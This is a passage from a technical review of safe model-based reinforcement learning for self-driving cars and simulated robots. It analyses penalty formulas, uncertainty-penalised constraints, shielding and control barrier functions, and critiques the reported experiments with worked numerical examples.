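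In an unfamiliar scene, the set has to be wide to be sure of containing what actually happens. If it includes the possibility that a lorry 20 metres ahead stops dead, every action may have a negative worst-case value. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the action the car chooses, even if the lorry is driving steadily. Thomas and colleagues expect the condition to fail far from the data, but think it is plausible in states that the vehicle has already visited.

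### What the algorithm does instead

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) is the practical version. It starts by collecting data with random actions. Then it repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the current policy for an episode and add the experience to the data.
2. Refit an ensemble of dynamics models.
3. Recalculate $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.
4. Start rollouts from recorded states and follow the policy for ten steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
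5. Train the value network and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% predicted experience.

When a next state fails the engineer's test, its value target is $-C/(1-\gamma)$. The policy can therefore learn to avoid a violation that has occurred only in a rollout. Prediction takes place only during training, so the vehicle needs only the policy at run time. This is an advantage over methods that search for a new plan at every step.

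SMBPO departs furthest from the theorem in its value update, where it averages over the networks instead of taking the minimum because averaging worked better in practice. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration. If one network wrongly predicts that pulling away causes a crash, a car that acts on the worst prediction may never pull away, and so never collect the data that would correct the network.

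Averaging weakens the protection, though. Let $C = 0.3$, which satisfies the formula when $H^*$ is 25 and makes a violation worth $-30$. After accelerating, four of five networks predict that the pedestrian stays on the kerb, which leads to a state worth 60, and the fifth predicts a collision. All five predict that braking leads to a state worth 40. The average for accelerating is

$$\frac{4 \times 60 - 30}{5} = 42 ,$$

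so the car accelerates if the immediate rewards are equal. The minimum is $-30$, and a car that used it would brake. To make the averaging car brake, $C$ would have to exceed 0.4. If only one network in ten predicted the collision, it would have to exceed 1.4. The formula takes no account of how many networks disagree.

The ensemble also does not meet the theorem's definition of calibration. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the networks' mean predictions as the set of next states, but five single-point predictions of a pedestrian's position will almost never include his exact position. A calibrated model would need a region around each prediction, wide enough to cover the largest prediction error in any situation.

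$H^*$ is also unknown, so the formula has to use the rollout length $H$ instead. At ten decisions a second, ten steps cover one second, but the car on the dry road needs 2.5 seconds. With $H = 10$, the formula requires a $C$ of only about 0.11. Under that penalty, an action that makes a collision certain 25 steps later could be worth as much as 13.7, which is more than a safe action that earns nothing. A longer rollout would help, but prediction errors would have more steps to build up.

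Finally, the theorem concerns a policy that always takes the highest-value action, but SMBPO uses soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions and samples each training action from the policy's distribution.

### Robots that must not fall

The original paper uses the car and pedestrian only as an illustration. Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. A violation, which ends the episode, is a fall for Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, and the head touching the ground for a version of HalfCheetah. The standard Hopper, Ant and Humanoid tasks include a bonus for staying upright, which the researchers removed so that the reward would not already encode safety.

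They compared SMBPO with six other methods. Two were versions of MBPO, the model-based algorithm that SMBPO extends, one with no penalty and one with the upright bonus restored. The other four learn without a dynamics model. One is Recovery RL, and the other three adjust a penalty on predicted risk, filter out risky actions, or do both.

The researchers trained each method five times and plotted return against the total number of violations during training. SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the four model-free methods with far fewer violations. Unpenalised MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but committed more violations. Even with $C = 0$, a fall lowers the return of a robot that is running well, because it receives no reward afterwards.

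The comparison with MBPO is cleaner because only the reward differs. The model-free methods could not learn about violations from rollouts, and they shared settings that the researchers had tuned for Recovery RL. Their safety networks multiplied the weight of a future violation by 0.5 or 0.6 for each step ahead, so at 0.6 a fall five steps ahead counts 8% as much as an immediate one. Other settings might have suited the other three model-free methods better.

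When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand instead of using the formula, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. SMBPO still caused violations during training, as any method must if it starts with random actions and no model. Zhang and Guo later compared SMBPO with their own model-free penalty and found mixed results, so its advantage over model-free methods may depend on which ones it is compared with.

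### When outcomes are random

On a road, the same action sometimes leads to a collision and sometimes does not. The appendix to the SMBPO paper sketches an extension for this case, without experiments. An action is $p$-irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual violation is at least $p$ even when the vehicle drives as safely as possible afterwards. Otherwise the action is $p$-safe. The extension also makes the assumption about the horizon probabilistic. After a $p$-irrecoverable action, the chance of a violation within $H$ steps is assumed to be at least $q$, whatever the vehicle does.

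To guarantee that every $p$-safe action has a higher value than every $p$-irrecoverable one, the derivation requires

$$(q\gamma^H - p)\,C > r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min} .$$

Thomas and colleagues note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. Since $\gamma^H$ is also less than 1, the factor in front of $C$ is negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive, so no penalty satisfies the condition. The appendix still gives a formula for $C$, but only by dividing by the negative factor without reversing the inequality.

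The crossing shows why no finite penalty can work. With the threshold $p$ at 1%, one way of driving could carry a risk of 0.99% and another a risk of 1.01%. The first counts as safe and the second as irrecoverable, but their expected penalties are almost equal, so a slightly higher reward for the second makes it the better choice. Raising the penalty $C$ helps with this pair, but the same problem can arise with another pair whose risks are even closer together.

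A finite penalty is possible if there is a gap in the risks, because $q$ can exceed $p$ when no action has a risk near $p$. Suppose every action either carries a risk below 1% or leads to a violation within 25 steps at least 90% of the time. Then $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.9$, and $C$ only has to exceed about 0.43. Such a gap is unlikely in traffic, because driving slightly faster past a pedestrian usually makes the pass slightly more dangerous.

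### The smallest penalty that works

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) handle randomness by looking for a policy that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, rather than one that keeps it below a chosen level. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for which every optimal policy minimises this probability, whatever the task rewards. They treat only the violation itself as unsafe, so the engineer again does not need to identify irrecoverable states.

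Two properties of the problem bound the Minmax penalty. The diameter measures how many steps it can take to reach an end state. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy can change the probability of reaching an unsafe end state. A penalty is always large enough if it exceeds the range of the rewards multiplied by the diameter and divided by the controllability.

For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a trip takes up to 20 steps, and the smallest relevant difference in collision probability is one percentage point, a penalty above $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$ is enough. If the difference is a hundredth of a percentage point, this threshold rises to 200,000. When the difference can be arbitrarily small, as at the crossing, the threshold has no upper limit.

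The bound may be far above the true minimum, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that calculating the minimum accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A needlessly large penalty still eventually produces a safe policy but can slow learning. Their practical algorithm estimates a penalty from the learned value function. In a grid world with lava, an agent trained this way took a short or a long route to the goal, depending on how often it randomly slipped.

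In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) set the penalty for a violation to the difference between the highest and lowest state values estimated so far. For the car with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values without any penalty lie between 0 and 100, so the penalty starts at no more than 100. SMBPO's formula gives a total penalty of 29 at ten decisions a second and 251 at fifty. The simpler penalty can grow as states close to a violation lose value, and it requires no estimate of $H^*$.

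It also works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but with a model-free one the vehicle has to commit violations before it can learn from the penalty. The results for both methods come from simulated control tasks, not from driving.

### Blocking the action instead

Software can also use its predictions at run time to block the policy's dangerous actions. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) samples several futures from a world model at every step, assuming that the current policy stays in control. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

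The length of the prediction also matters here. At 20 metres per second, a check that covers one second would detect a stationary pedestrian at about 20 metres, but the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the backup policy would take over in an irrecoverable state. Even if it takes over in time, the car stays safe only if the backup policy has learned its own task well.

In Safety Gym, where simulated robots move among hazards, control kept switching between the two policies. The main policy headed for its goal through a hazard, the backup braked, and the main policy headed for the hazard again. Because the main policy was never penalised for these attempts, it did not learn to stop making them. Goodall and Belardinelli solved this by penalising it for predicted violations, which also made training more stable. Their complete system, which combined the penalty with blocking dangerous actions,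 had far fewer violations than the other safety methods they tested.

### Forecasting violations in recorded traffic

The closest test in driving gives the policy predicted violations as an input and leaves the reward unchanged. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, train a network to forecast how many steps remain until the next violation. The network divides the next 60 steps into two-step intervals and assigns a probability to each. The policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations, so it can learn to slow down when a violation is most likely within the next few steps.

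The forecaster learns from the policy's own trajectories, so, like the collision predictors, it depends on how past policies drove. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes the estimates of danger worse and the policy less safe. Keeping old violations in the training data, as Keswani and Bhattacharyya do, slows this process, but those violations reflect how worse policies drove.

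They tested the forecasts with five algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes. The cars drove in a simulator through scenes recorded by Waymo and scenes from nuPlan, and the other vehicles reacted to them. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to the cost. The table shows the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, without and then with forecasts, over 1,000 scenes not used in training.

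| Algorithm | Waymo, cost | Waymo, success | nuPlan, cost | nuPlan, success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

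The cost was lower with forecasts in seven of the ten comparisons, and the success rate was higher in six. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. With TRPO-PID on nuPlan, the car reached its destination more often, but the cost more than doubled. Every policy's cost was at least seven times that of replaying the recorded human driving, which was 0.16 on the Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan.

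Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of these differences are statistically significant. Their test pairs results by scene, so it accounts for chance in the choice of scenes but not in training, which can change a policy considerably. They trained each method with four random seeds and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

They recommend PPO-Lagrangian with forecasts for uses where safety matters most. This method reduced the cost on both datasets, and when they trained a policy on one dataset and tested it on the other. But in three of those four tests the car reached its destination less often. For instance, when a policy trained on Waymo scenes drove in nuPlan, the cost fell from 2.85 to 1.61 and the success rate fell from 65% to 49%.

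The benefit of the forecasts was clearer when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels. With forecasts, it stayed below 3 at every level tested, and the steering and acceleration commands varied less. The forecaster received the same noisy readings as the policy, so the improvement did not come from cleaner data. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the forecasts stabilise the policy. However, random errors in distance are a mild test, since real sensors can also miss an object entirely.

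## Tightening the safety constraint when the model is uncertain

A limit on expected cost protects people only if the predicted cost is right. Suppose an engineer accepts a collision on 2% of approaches to the pedestrian crossing, which sets the cost limit at 0.02. The dynamics model predicts a 1% chance that the pedestrian steps out, but the real chance is 3%. A policy that always accelerates then meets the limit with a predicted cost of 0.01, even though its real cost is 0.03.

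*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) allows for such errors by adding the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. Its method, CAP, does not change the reward.

### Uncertainty as a cost

MOPO's argument about lost return works for cost too. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the real expected total cost of a policy. If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the dynamics model's error for every state and action, then

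$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the largest total cost that any policy can run up from any state. A policy whose penalised cost stays within the limit in the model therefore stays within it in reality.

At the crossing there can be at most one collision, so $\beta = 1$. The model's error is 0.02, the difference between the two probabilities. Ignoring discounting, the penalised cost of accelerating is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, which equals the real cost and breaks the limit. (CAP's proof confuses the same two versions of total variation as MOPO's, but here it does no harm. Costs are never negative, so the smaller version is enough.)

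A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on the reward. For the car behind the lorry, following scored higher than overtaking once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.2, but if the reward for overtaking were 100 instead of 10, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 28. If the uncertainty is in the constraint instead, a policy that breaks the limit is ruled out however high its reward. The limit applies to an average, though, so a policy can still meet it while taking a few very uncertain actions.

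### How many visits the guarantee needs

When there are finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues can calculate a suitable $u$ from visit counts:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}} .$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n(s,a)$ is again the visit count. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the penalised limit also meets the real one.

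For a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 9.9, so $u$ is about $8.9/\sqrt{n}$. The model's error cannot exceed 1, so $u$ is uninformative when it is above 1. A state-action pair needs about 80 visits before $u$ falls below 1, and about 8,000 before it falls to 0.1.

The guarantee also extends to every policy the software produces during training. If there are $K$ rounds, each may fail with probability $\delta/K$, which puts an extra factor of $K$ inside the logarithm. For 30 rounds, $u$ rises to $10.3/\sqrt{n}$, and even for a million rounds it would rise only to $13.8/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee doesn't cover the policy that gathers the first data. For the policies it does cover, it keeps expected cost within the limit, but bad events can still happen.

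The factor $\gamma\beta$ makes the penalty far larger than $u$. If each step costs 0 or 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted cost can reach 100, so the penalty is $99u$. The limit in the gridworld experiments is 0.1, apparently as an average per step. Even a policy that never incurred real cost would need an average $u$ of about 0.001 to meet this limit, which would require about 78 million visits to each state-action pair it uses. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty this cautious may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint.

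### Letting experience set the weight

In practice, they replace the theoretical penalty with $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjust $\kappa$ as training goes on. For the gridworlds, the software starts at $\kappa = 10$ and halves it until at least one policy meets the limit. After each round it runs the new policy in the real environment, measures the cost $J_c$, compares it with the limit $C$, and sets

$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - C),$$

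where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If the result is negative, $\kappa$ becomes zero.

Suppose the limit is two skids per drive, with $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. A drive with five skids raises $\kappa$ to 1.3, and the next policy will be less likely to take unfamiliar actions. A drive with no skids lowers $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.8.

The rule suits frequent, minor violations like these much better than collisions. With a limit of one collision in 1,000 drives, each clean drive lowers $\kappa$ by 0.0001 and a collision raises it by 0.0999. These changes balance only if the car collides about once in 1,000 drives. If it collides less often, $\kappa$ keeps falling, so the rule pushes the collision rate up towards the limit. The rule also corrects a $\kappa$ that is too low only after a collision, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

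Many CMDP algorithms adjust the cost multiplier $\mu$ in the same way. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of safe reinforcement-learning methods on driving tasks, reports that adjusting such multipliers made learning curves oscillate and that the results depended heavily on the starting value and the learning rate. CAP's $\kappa$ may have the same weakness, since it oscillated as it decreased in the gridworlds.

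### From gridworlds to a racing game

Ma and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, in which each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. Training lasted 30 rounds of 500 steps. The table gives averages over the 100 worlds.

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
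| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive weight produced no violations in any of the 100 worlds and earned more reward than every fixed weight except zero. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the experiment used a tuned penalty instead of the theorem's. Its 15,000 steps average about 59 visits per state-action pair, and at that count the theoretical $u$ is still above 1. The result therefore supports the tuned penalty. According to the appendix, the first policy may also break the limit, so the violation count presumably excludes it.

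The two larger tests use neural networks. On HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, with a limit of half the average speed of an unconstrained robot. Car-Racing, the only test that involves driving, has one car on a randomly generated track with no other traffic. The input is a 64-by-64-pixel image from above. Each step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the limit is zero. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are constrained methods that learn without a dynamics model.

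| Task and method | Episodes | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | | | | |
| CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 670 | 97.6 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 100 | 456 | 84.6 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160.2 | 202.8 |
| Car-Racing (limit 0) | | | | |
| CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
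| PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 |
| FOCOPS | 200 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

With 100 training episodes each, the other methods never broke HalfCheetah's speed limit, because they hadn't yet learned to run. With ten times as much training, they earned about as much reward as CAP but broke the limit in 11% and 20% of their episodes, compared with 1.7% for CAP.

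On Car-Racing, CAP's car skidded in nearly half of its training episodes. An untrained policy is bound to skid at first, and the average cost had fallen to 0.4 by the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian's car learned to stand still, which is the only reason it had no violations after the first 200 episodes.

A fixed weight of 1 was safer than CAP's adaptive weight on both tasks, with no violations on HalfCheetah and 30.3 on Car-Racing, but its returns were lower, at 1,093 and 6.2. The advantage of adapting $\kappa$ is that it finds a workable value without the whole series of experiments.

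### Why the guarantee stops at the grid

States in these larger tasks rarely repeat, so visit counts aren't useful. On HalfCheetah, CAP follows MOPO and sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. On Car-Racing, $u$ is the disagreement among five networks about the next latent state. Neither is an upper bound on the dynamics model's error. The latent version may also have the problem that Berger and colleagues described in similar models, where disagreement drops while the error keeps growing.

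The deep version also has to learn the cost function, so it can predict the wrong cost even when it predicts the state correctly. $\kappa$ comes from feedback on past drives, whereas the theorem requires $\gamma\beta$.

The planner also departs from the theorem. For HalfCheetah, it simulates 500 sampled action sequences of 30 steps each. It keeps the 50 with the highest rewards among those within the limit, then samples again around them, for five rounds. Violations more than 30 steps ahead don't count. If fewer than 50 sequences meet the limit, the planner keeps the 50 with the lowest penalised cost, so the robot acts even when no sequence is acceptable. In a car, this planner could rank a predicted collision as better than an unfamiliar swerve if $\kappa u$ for the swerve were large enough.

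### When every action is too uncertain

The main objection to these methods is that they can make a vehicle too cautious to be useful. With $\kappa$ fixed at 10, the HalfCheetah agent barely moved. Its speed, which is the cost in this task, was 5.4 against a limit of 152. A vehicle that doesn't move also gathers no data about moving, so its uncertainty never falls.

CAP's update can free HalfCheetah from this trap, since a robot standing still is far below its limit and $\kappa$ falls. It cannot do so on Car-Racing, where the limit is zero, because $J_c - C$ is never negative and $\kappa$ therefore never falls. An engineer who tolerates no collisions would face the same problem.

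*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that limits predicted cost and model uncertainty separately, each with its own adaptive multiplier. An unfamiliar but harmless manoeuvre therefore no longer counts towards the collision limit, though it may still exceed the uncertainty limit. The tests include a navigation task with a simplified simulated car.

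Stopping can do harm in traffic, too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving With Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) attributes congestion and slow travel to methods that act conservatively without estimating their confidence in an action. Its algorithm, Lag-U, estimates model uncertainty with a deep ensemble. It uses the estimate during training to encourage exploration and adjust the safety constraint, and after deployment to decide when to switch to a safer action.

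The same uncertainty estimate that makes the car careful once deployed also leads it to explore unfamiliar situations in training. This directly addresses the shortage of data, but it requires a simulator in which exploring is safe. The paper reports that Lag-U outperforms other safe reinforcement-learning methods and avoids extreme caution. But because Lag-U uses the estimate in three ways, the overall improvement doesn't show whether adjusting the constraint helped.

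### Inflating only the doubtful costs

Some of the excess caution comes from how the software trains its safety critic, a network that estimates the total future cost of an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains this network to overestimate the probability of failure. Training raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so an untried action looks dangerous until experience shows otherwise.

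Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that tightening the constraint this way can inflate or flatten the cost estimates everywhere. If the critic rates passing a pedestrian at half a metre, one metre and two metres as almost equally dangerous, the policy learns little about the benefit of leaving more room. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) raises its cost estimates mainly where it is unsure and already predicts a high cost.

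USC gets its uncertainty score $u$ from a single network. The score is high when an example affects the critic's parameters in a way that few other examples in the training batch do. The weight on conservatism is then

$$\tilde u = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When $u$ is 0, the critic learns costs as usual. When $u$ is 3, the weight is 1.4 for an action that looks safe and 2.8 for one that looks dangerous.

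After each update, the software also trains the critic on the most uncertain examples, using costs interpolated from similar examples with low uncertainty. On one task, removing this step raised the cost from 6.3 to 8.0. Interpolation assumes that cost changes smoothly between similar examples, which is unlikely to hold when a gap in traffic is just wide enough or just too narrow.

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on simulated robots. In four of the tasks, a small car has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The unconstrained agent in the table ignores cost.

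| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, USC | Reward, conservative critic | Reward, USC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CarGoal1 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 6.45 | 7.69 |

USC earned more reward than the conservative critic on three of the four tasks and nearly the same on CarGoal1, and its cost was lower on every task except CarButton1. The main claim is that USC cuts violations by about 40%, which matches its result on CarButton1 relative to the unconstrained agent, but the conservative critic cut the cost on that task slightly more. The cost limit appears to be 1 for CarGoal1 and 5 for the other three tasks, and USC's average cost met its limit only on CarGoal1.

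Comparing the critics' cost maps with the true ones on CarGoal2 provides the better evidence for Bethell and colleagues' diagnosis. The error in how cost changes from place to place was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 0.10 for USC. On that task, then, overestimating costs did distort the information the policy needs, although the conservative critic still separated safe places from unsafe ones best.

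### Handing over to a simpler planner

Zhou and colleagues avoid the standstill by having a conventional planner take over when the learned policy is uncertain. In their method, uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning, the planner generates seven candidate trajectories of six seconds each, discards those that would cause a collision, and picks the best of the rest. If none remain, it brakes. To check for collisions, it uses a simple prediction of how other road users will move, for example that they will continue in a straight line.

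Ten value networks compare the two options. Each estimates what happens if the car takes a given action now and follows the planner afterwards. The learned policy gets control only if its action meets all of these conditions:

- Its average value over the ten networks is at least as high as that of the planner's action.
- The share of networks that prefer it exceeds a set threshold.
- The training count is high enough for both actions.

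With a threshold of 0.5, a seven-to-three vote for pulling out would satisfy the second condition. But the planner would still take over if the networks had rarely trained on pulling out in such a state.

Zhou and colleagues want the combined system to perform at least as well as the planner alone. It will if the values are correct, because the car departs from the planner only when doing so is at least as good. But a majority of the ten networks can be wrong together, so this is more a design aim than a proven bound.

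They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator on a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. In one example, the policy was about to continue through the junction when the variance among the networks jumped from 0.007 to 0.028, in a situation the training data didn't cover. The planner took over and braked almost to a stop in front of another turning car, and 0.4 seconds later the policy resumed control and completed the turn.

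The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% over training, measured over 1,000 attempts at each stage. It beat the planner at every stage, whereas the learned policy alone was worse than the planner for about the first 120,000 steps. Stricter conditions didn't always help. Raising the voting threshold above 0.4 lowered the success rate because the planner overruled good decisions. Requiring a training count of more than about 80 also lowered it. At a threshold of 1 the policy never gets control, so too much caution can at worst reduce the car's performance to the planner's.

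That worst case depends on how well the planner handles unfamiliar scenes, such as a child chasing a ball, who doesn't keep moving in a straight line. The success rate also doesn't distinguish collisions from long stops, because Zhou and colleagues counted both a collision and a five-second stop as failures. Their reward was 0 for either failure and 1 for getting through, so it didn't make the policy prefer waiting to crashing.

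In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) give the car expert advice during training when its model uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The thresholds adapt, whereas Zhou and colleagues set theirs by hand. The method also limits how long the car relies on the expert.

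### A barrier that gives way to confidence

The most recent of these replies for driving is RUDC, a framework from Tongji University for intersections without traffic lights. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, filter the policy's actions through a control barrier function. This is a formula that is positive while the car is safe, and the filter keeps it from falling too fast. For another vehicle, the function is

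$$h = (\text{distance})^2 - d^2,$$

where $d$ is a safe distance that covers the size of both vehicles and a buffer. In its simplest form, the filter requires

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-k)\,h_t .$$

One version of RUDC uses $k = 0.1$ and makes ten decisions a second. Suppose $d$ is 4 metres and the other vehicle is stationary. At a distance of 10 metres, $h$ is 84 and may fall to 75.6 by the next decision, so the car may approach at about 4.3 metres per second. At 5 metres, it may approach at only 0.9 metres per second. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies the rule.

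RUDC makes the rule depend on the policy's uncertainty $\sigma$:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-k)\,h_t - \delta(\sigma).$$

The predicted $h_{t+1}$ includes a learned correction for errors in the vehicle model. The slack $\delta$ falls as the uncertainty $\sigma$ rises. It reaches zero at the 95th percentile of $\sigma$, and beyond the 97.5th it falls twice as steeply. The filter is therefore looser than the standard one in about 95% of situations and stricter in the rest.

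Five value networks each predict a distribution of returns, and $\sigma$ is computed from only the worst quarter of each distribution. The networks' disagreement about the average of that quarter measures model uncertainty, and the spread within the quarter measures aleatoric uncertainty. Because $\sigma$ combines both, the filter can stay strict among erratic drivers even after a lot of training. The policy itself maximises the average of the worst quarter, which already makes it cautious.

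The tests used a simulator where the other cars followed a rule-based model and gave way according to priority. The table shows results for the version with $k = 0.1$, averaged over three training runs. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen car is one that ran out of time without making enough progress.

| Test and filter | Success | Frozen | Violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
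| Random destinations | | | |
| No barrier | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed barrier | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Barrier with slack | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Left turn in dense traffic | | | |
| No barrier | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Barrier with slack | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

RUDC roughly halved the violations and slightly raised the success rate compared with using no barrier. The best competing method on the dense left turn repeatedly nudges unsafe actions towards safer ones. It succeeded in 81.6% of attempts there and committed violations in 16.5%.

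The fixed barrier shows how severe excessive caution can be, but it is a weak baseline. Li and colleagues describe choosing its settings to minimize violations, which can favor a car that hardly moves. Since the slack loosens the barrier 95% of the time, much of the gain might come from the loosening itself rather than from adjusting the slack to uncertainty. Comparing against a constant slack would have tested this, but the experiments don't include one. Kahn and colleagues ran a similar test by replacing their drone's uncertainty estimate with a constant.

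The slack also weakens the formal guarantee. Under the fixed rule, $h$ never becomes negative if it starts positive and the car can always carry out the required action. With a constant slack of $\delta$, $h$ can fall to $-\delta/k$. If $\delta = 0.5$ in the example above, the car may end up 3.3 metres from the other vehicle instead of 4. The buffer may absorb the difference, but the protection is weakest when the policy is confident, even if the policy is wrong.

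*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead weakens its filter's correction as uncertainty grows. An ensemble of safety critics defines the constraint, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their outputs. With the scaling factors set to 1, the filter applies only $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the correction needed to satisfy the constraint. It applies the full correction when $\sigma$ is 0, half when $\sigma$ is 1, and a tenth when $\sigma$ is 3.

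The two designs conflict less than they seem to, because RUDC responds to uncertainty in its policy and the newer design responds to uncertainty in its critics. RUDC calculates its barrier from the vehicles' positions and speeds, so uncertainty about the policy is a reason to rely on the barrier. In the newer design, the constraint comes from the learned critics, and a correction based on a bad estimate could steer the car into danger. But when a scene is new to the critics, the newer design's filter leaves the policy's action almost unchanged, even though the scene is probably new to the policy as well.

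## The assumption that observations are accurate

Every method so far evaluates actions using a network's predictions from the vehicle's observation of the scene. If the observation leaves out a parked van, the prediction can be wrong for the actual road even if it is accurate for the observed one. The assumption that the vehicle observes the true state is easy to overlook because the penalties depend on it in several places.

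### Where the penalties rely on it

The uncertainty $u(s,a)$ describes how unreliable a network is in state $s$. On the road, the software has only the observed state $\tilde s$, so it computes $u(\tilde s,a)$. A policy trained on a penalised reward does not compute $u$ while driving, but it has learned how cautious to be in each state. If the observation is wrong, the policy applies the caution it learned for $\tilde s$ rather than for the true state $s$.

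A rollout starts from an observed or recorded state. The dynamics model moves the objects in that state forward and would not normally add any that are missing. The engineer's test for a safety violation then checks whether the car overlaps any object in the predicted state, so it cannot detect a collision with an object that perception missed. In a simulator, the test can use true positions. But if the data were recorded on real roads, with positions taken from the car's own sensors, they will show a near miss with an undetected cyclist as an uneventful drive.

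The theoretical guarantees fail as well, even with a perfect dynamics model. MOPO's lower bound on the real return applies to a policy that acts on the true state $s$, but the car acts on the observed state $\tilde s$. Thomas and colleagues require a set of predicted next states that always contains the true one. If the prediction starts from a road wrongly observed as empty, the road is empty in every state in the set, so planning for the worst of them gives no protection.

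Experiments in simulators can satisfy the assumption without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator's semantic camera, which takes its object labels from the simulator's record of the scene. They measured the ensemble's variance at states recorded with this camera and started rollouts from the same states. The collision term in the reward used the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians. Their robustness test added random noise, equal to 10% of the control range, to the steering command but none to the camera image. The policies trained by reinforcement learning drove about as far as before, so they can tolerate inexact steering.

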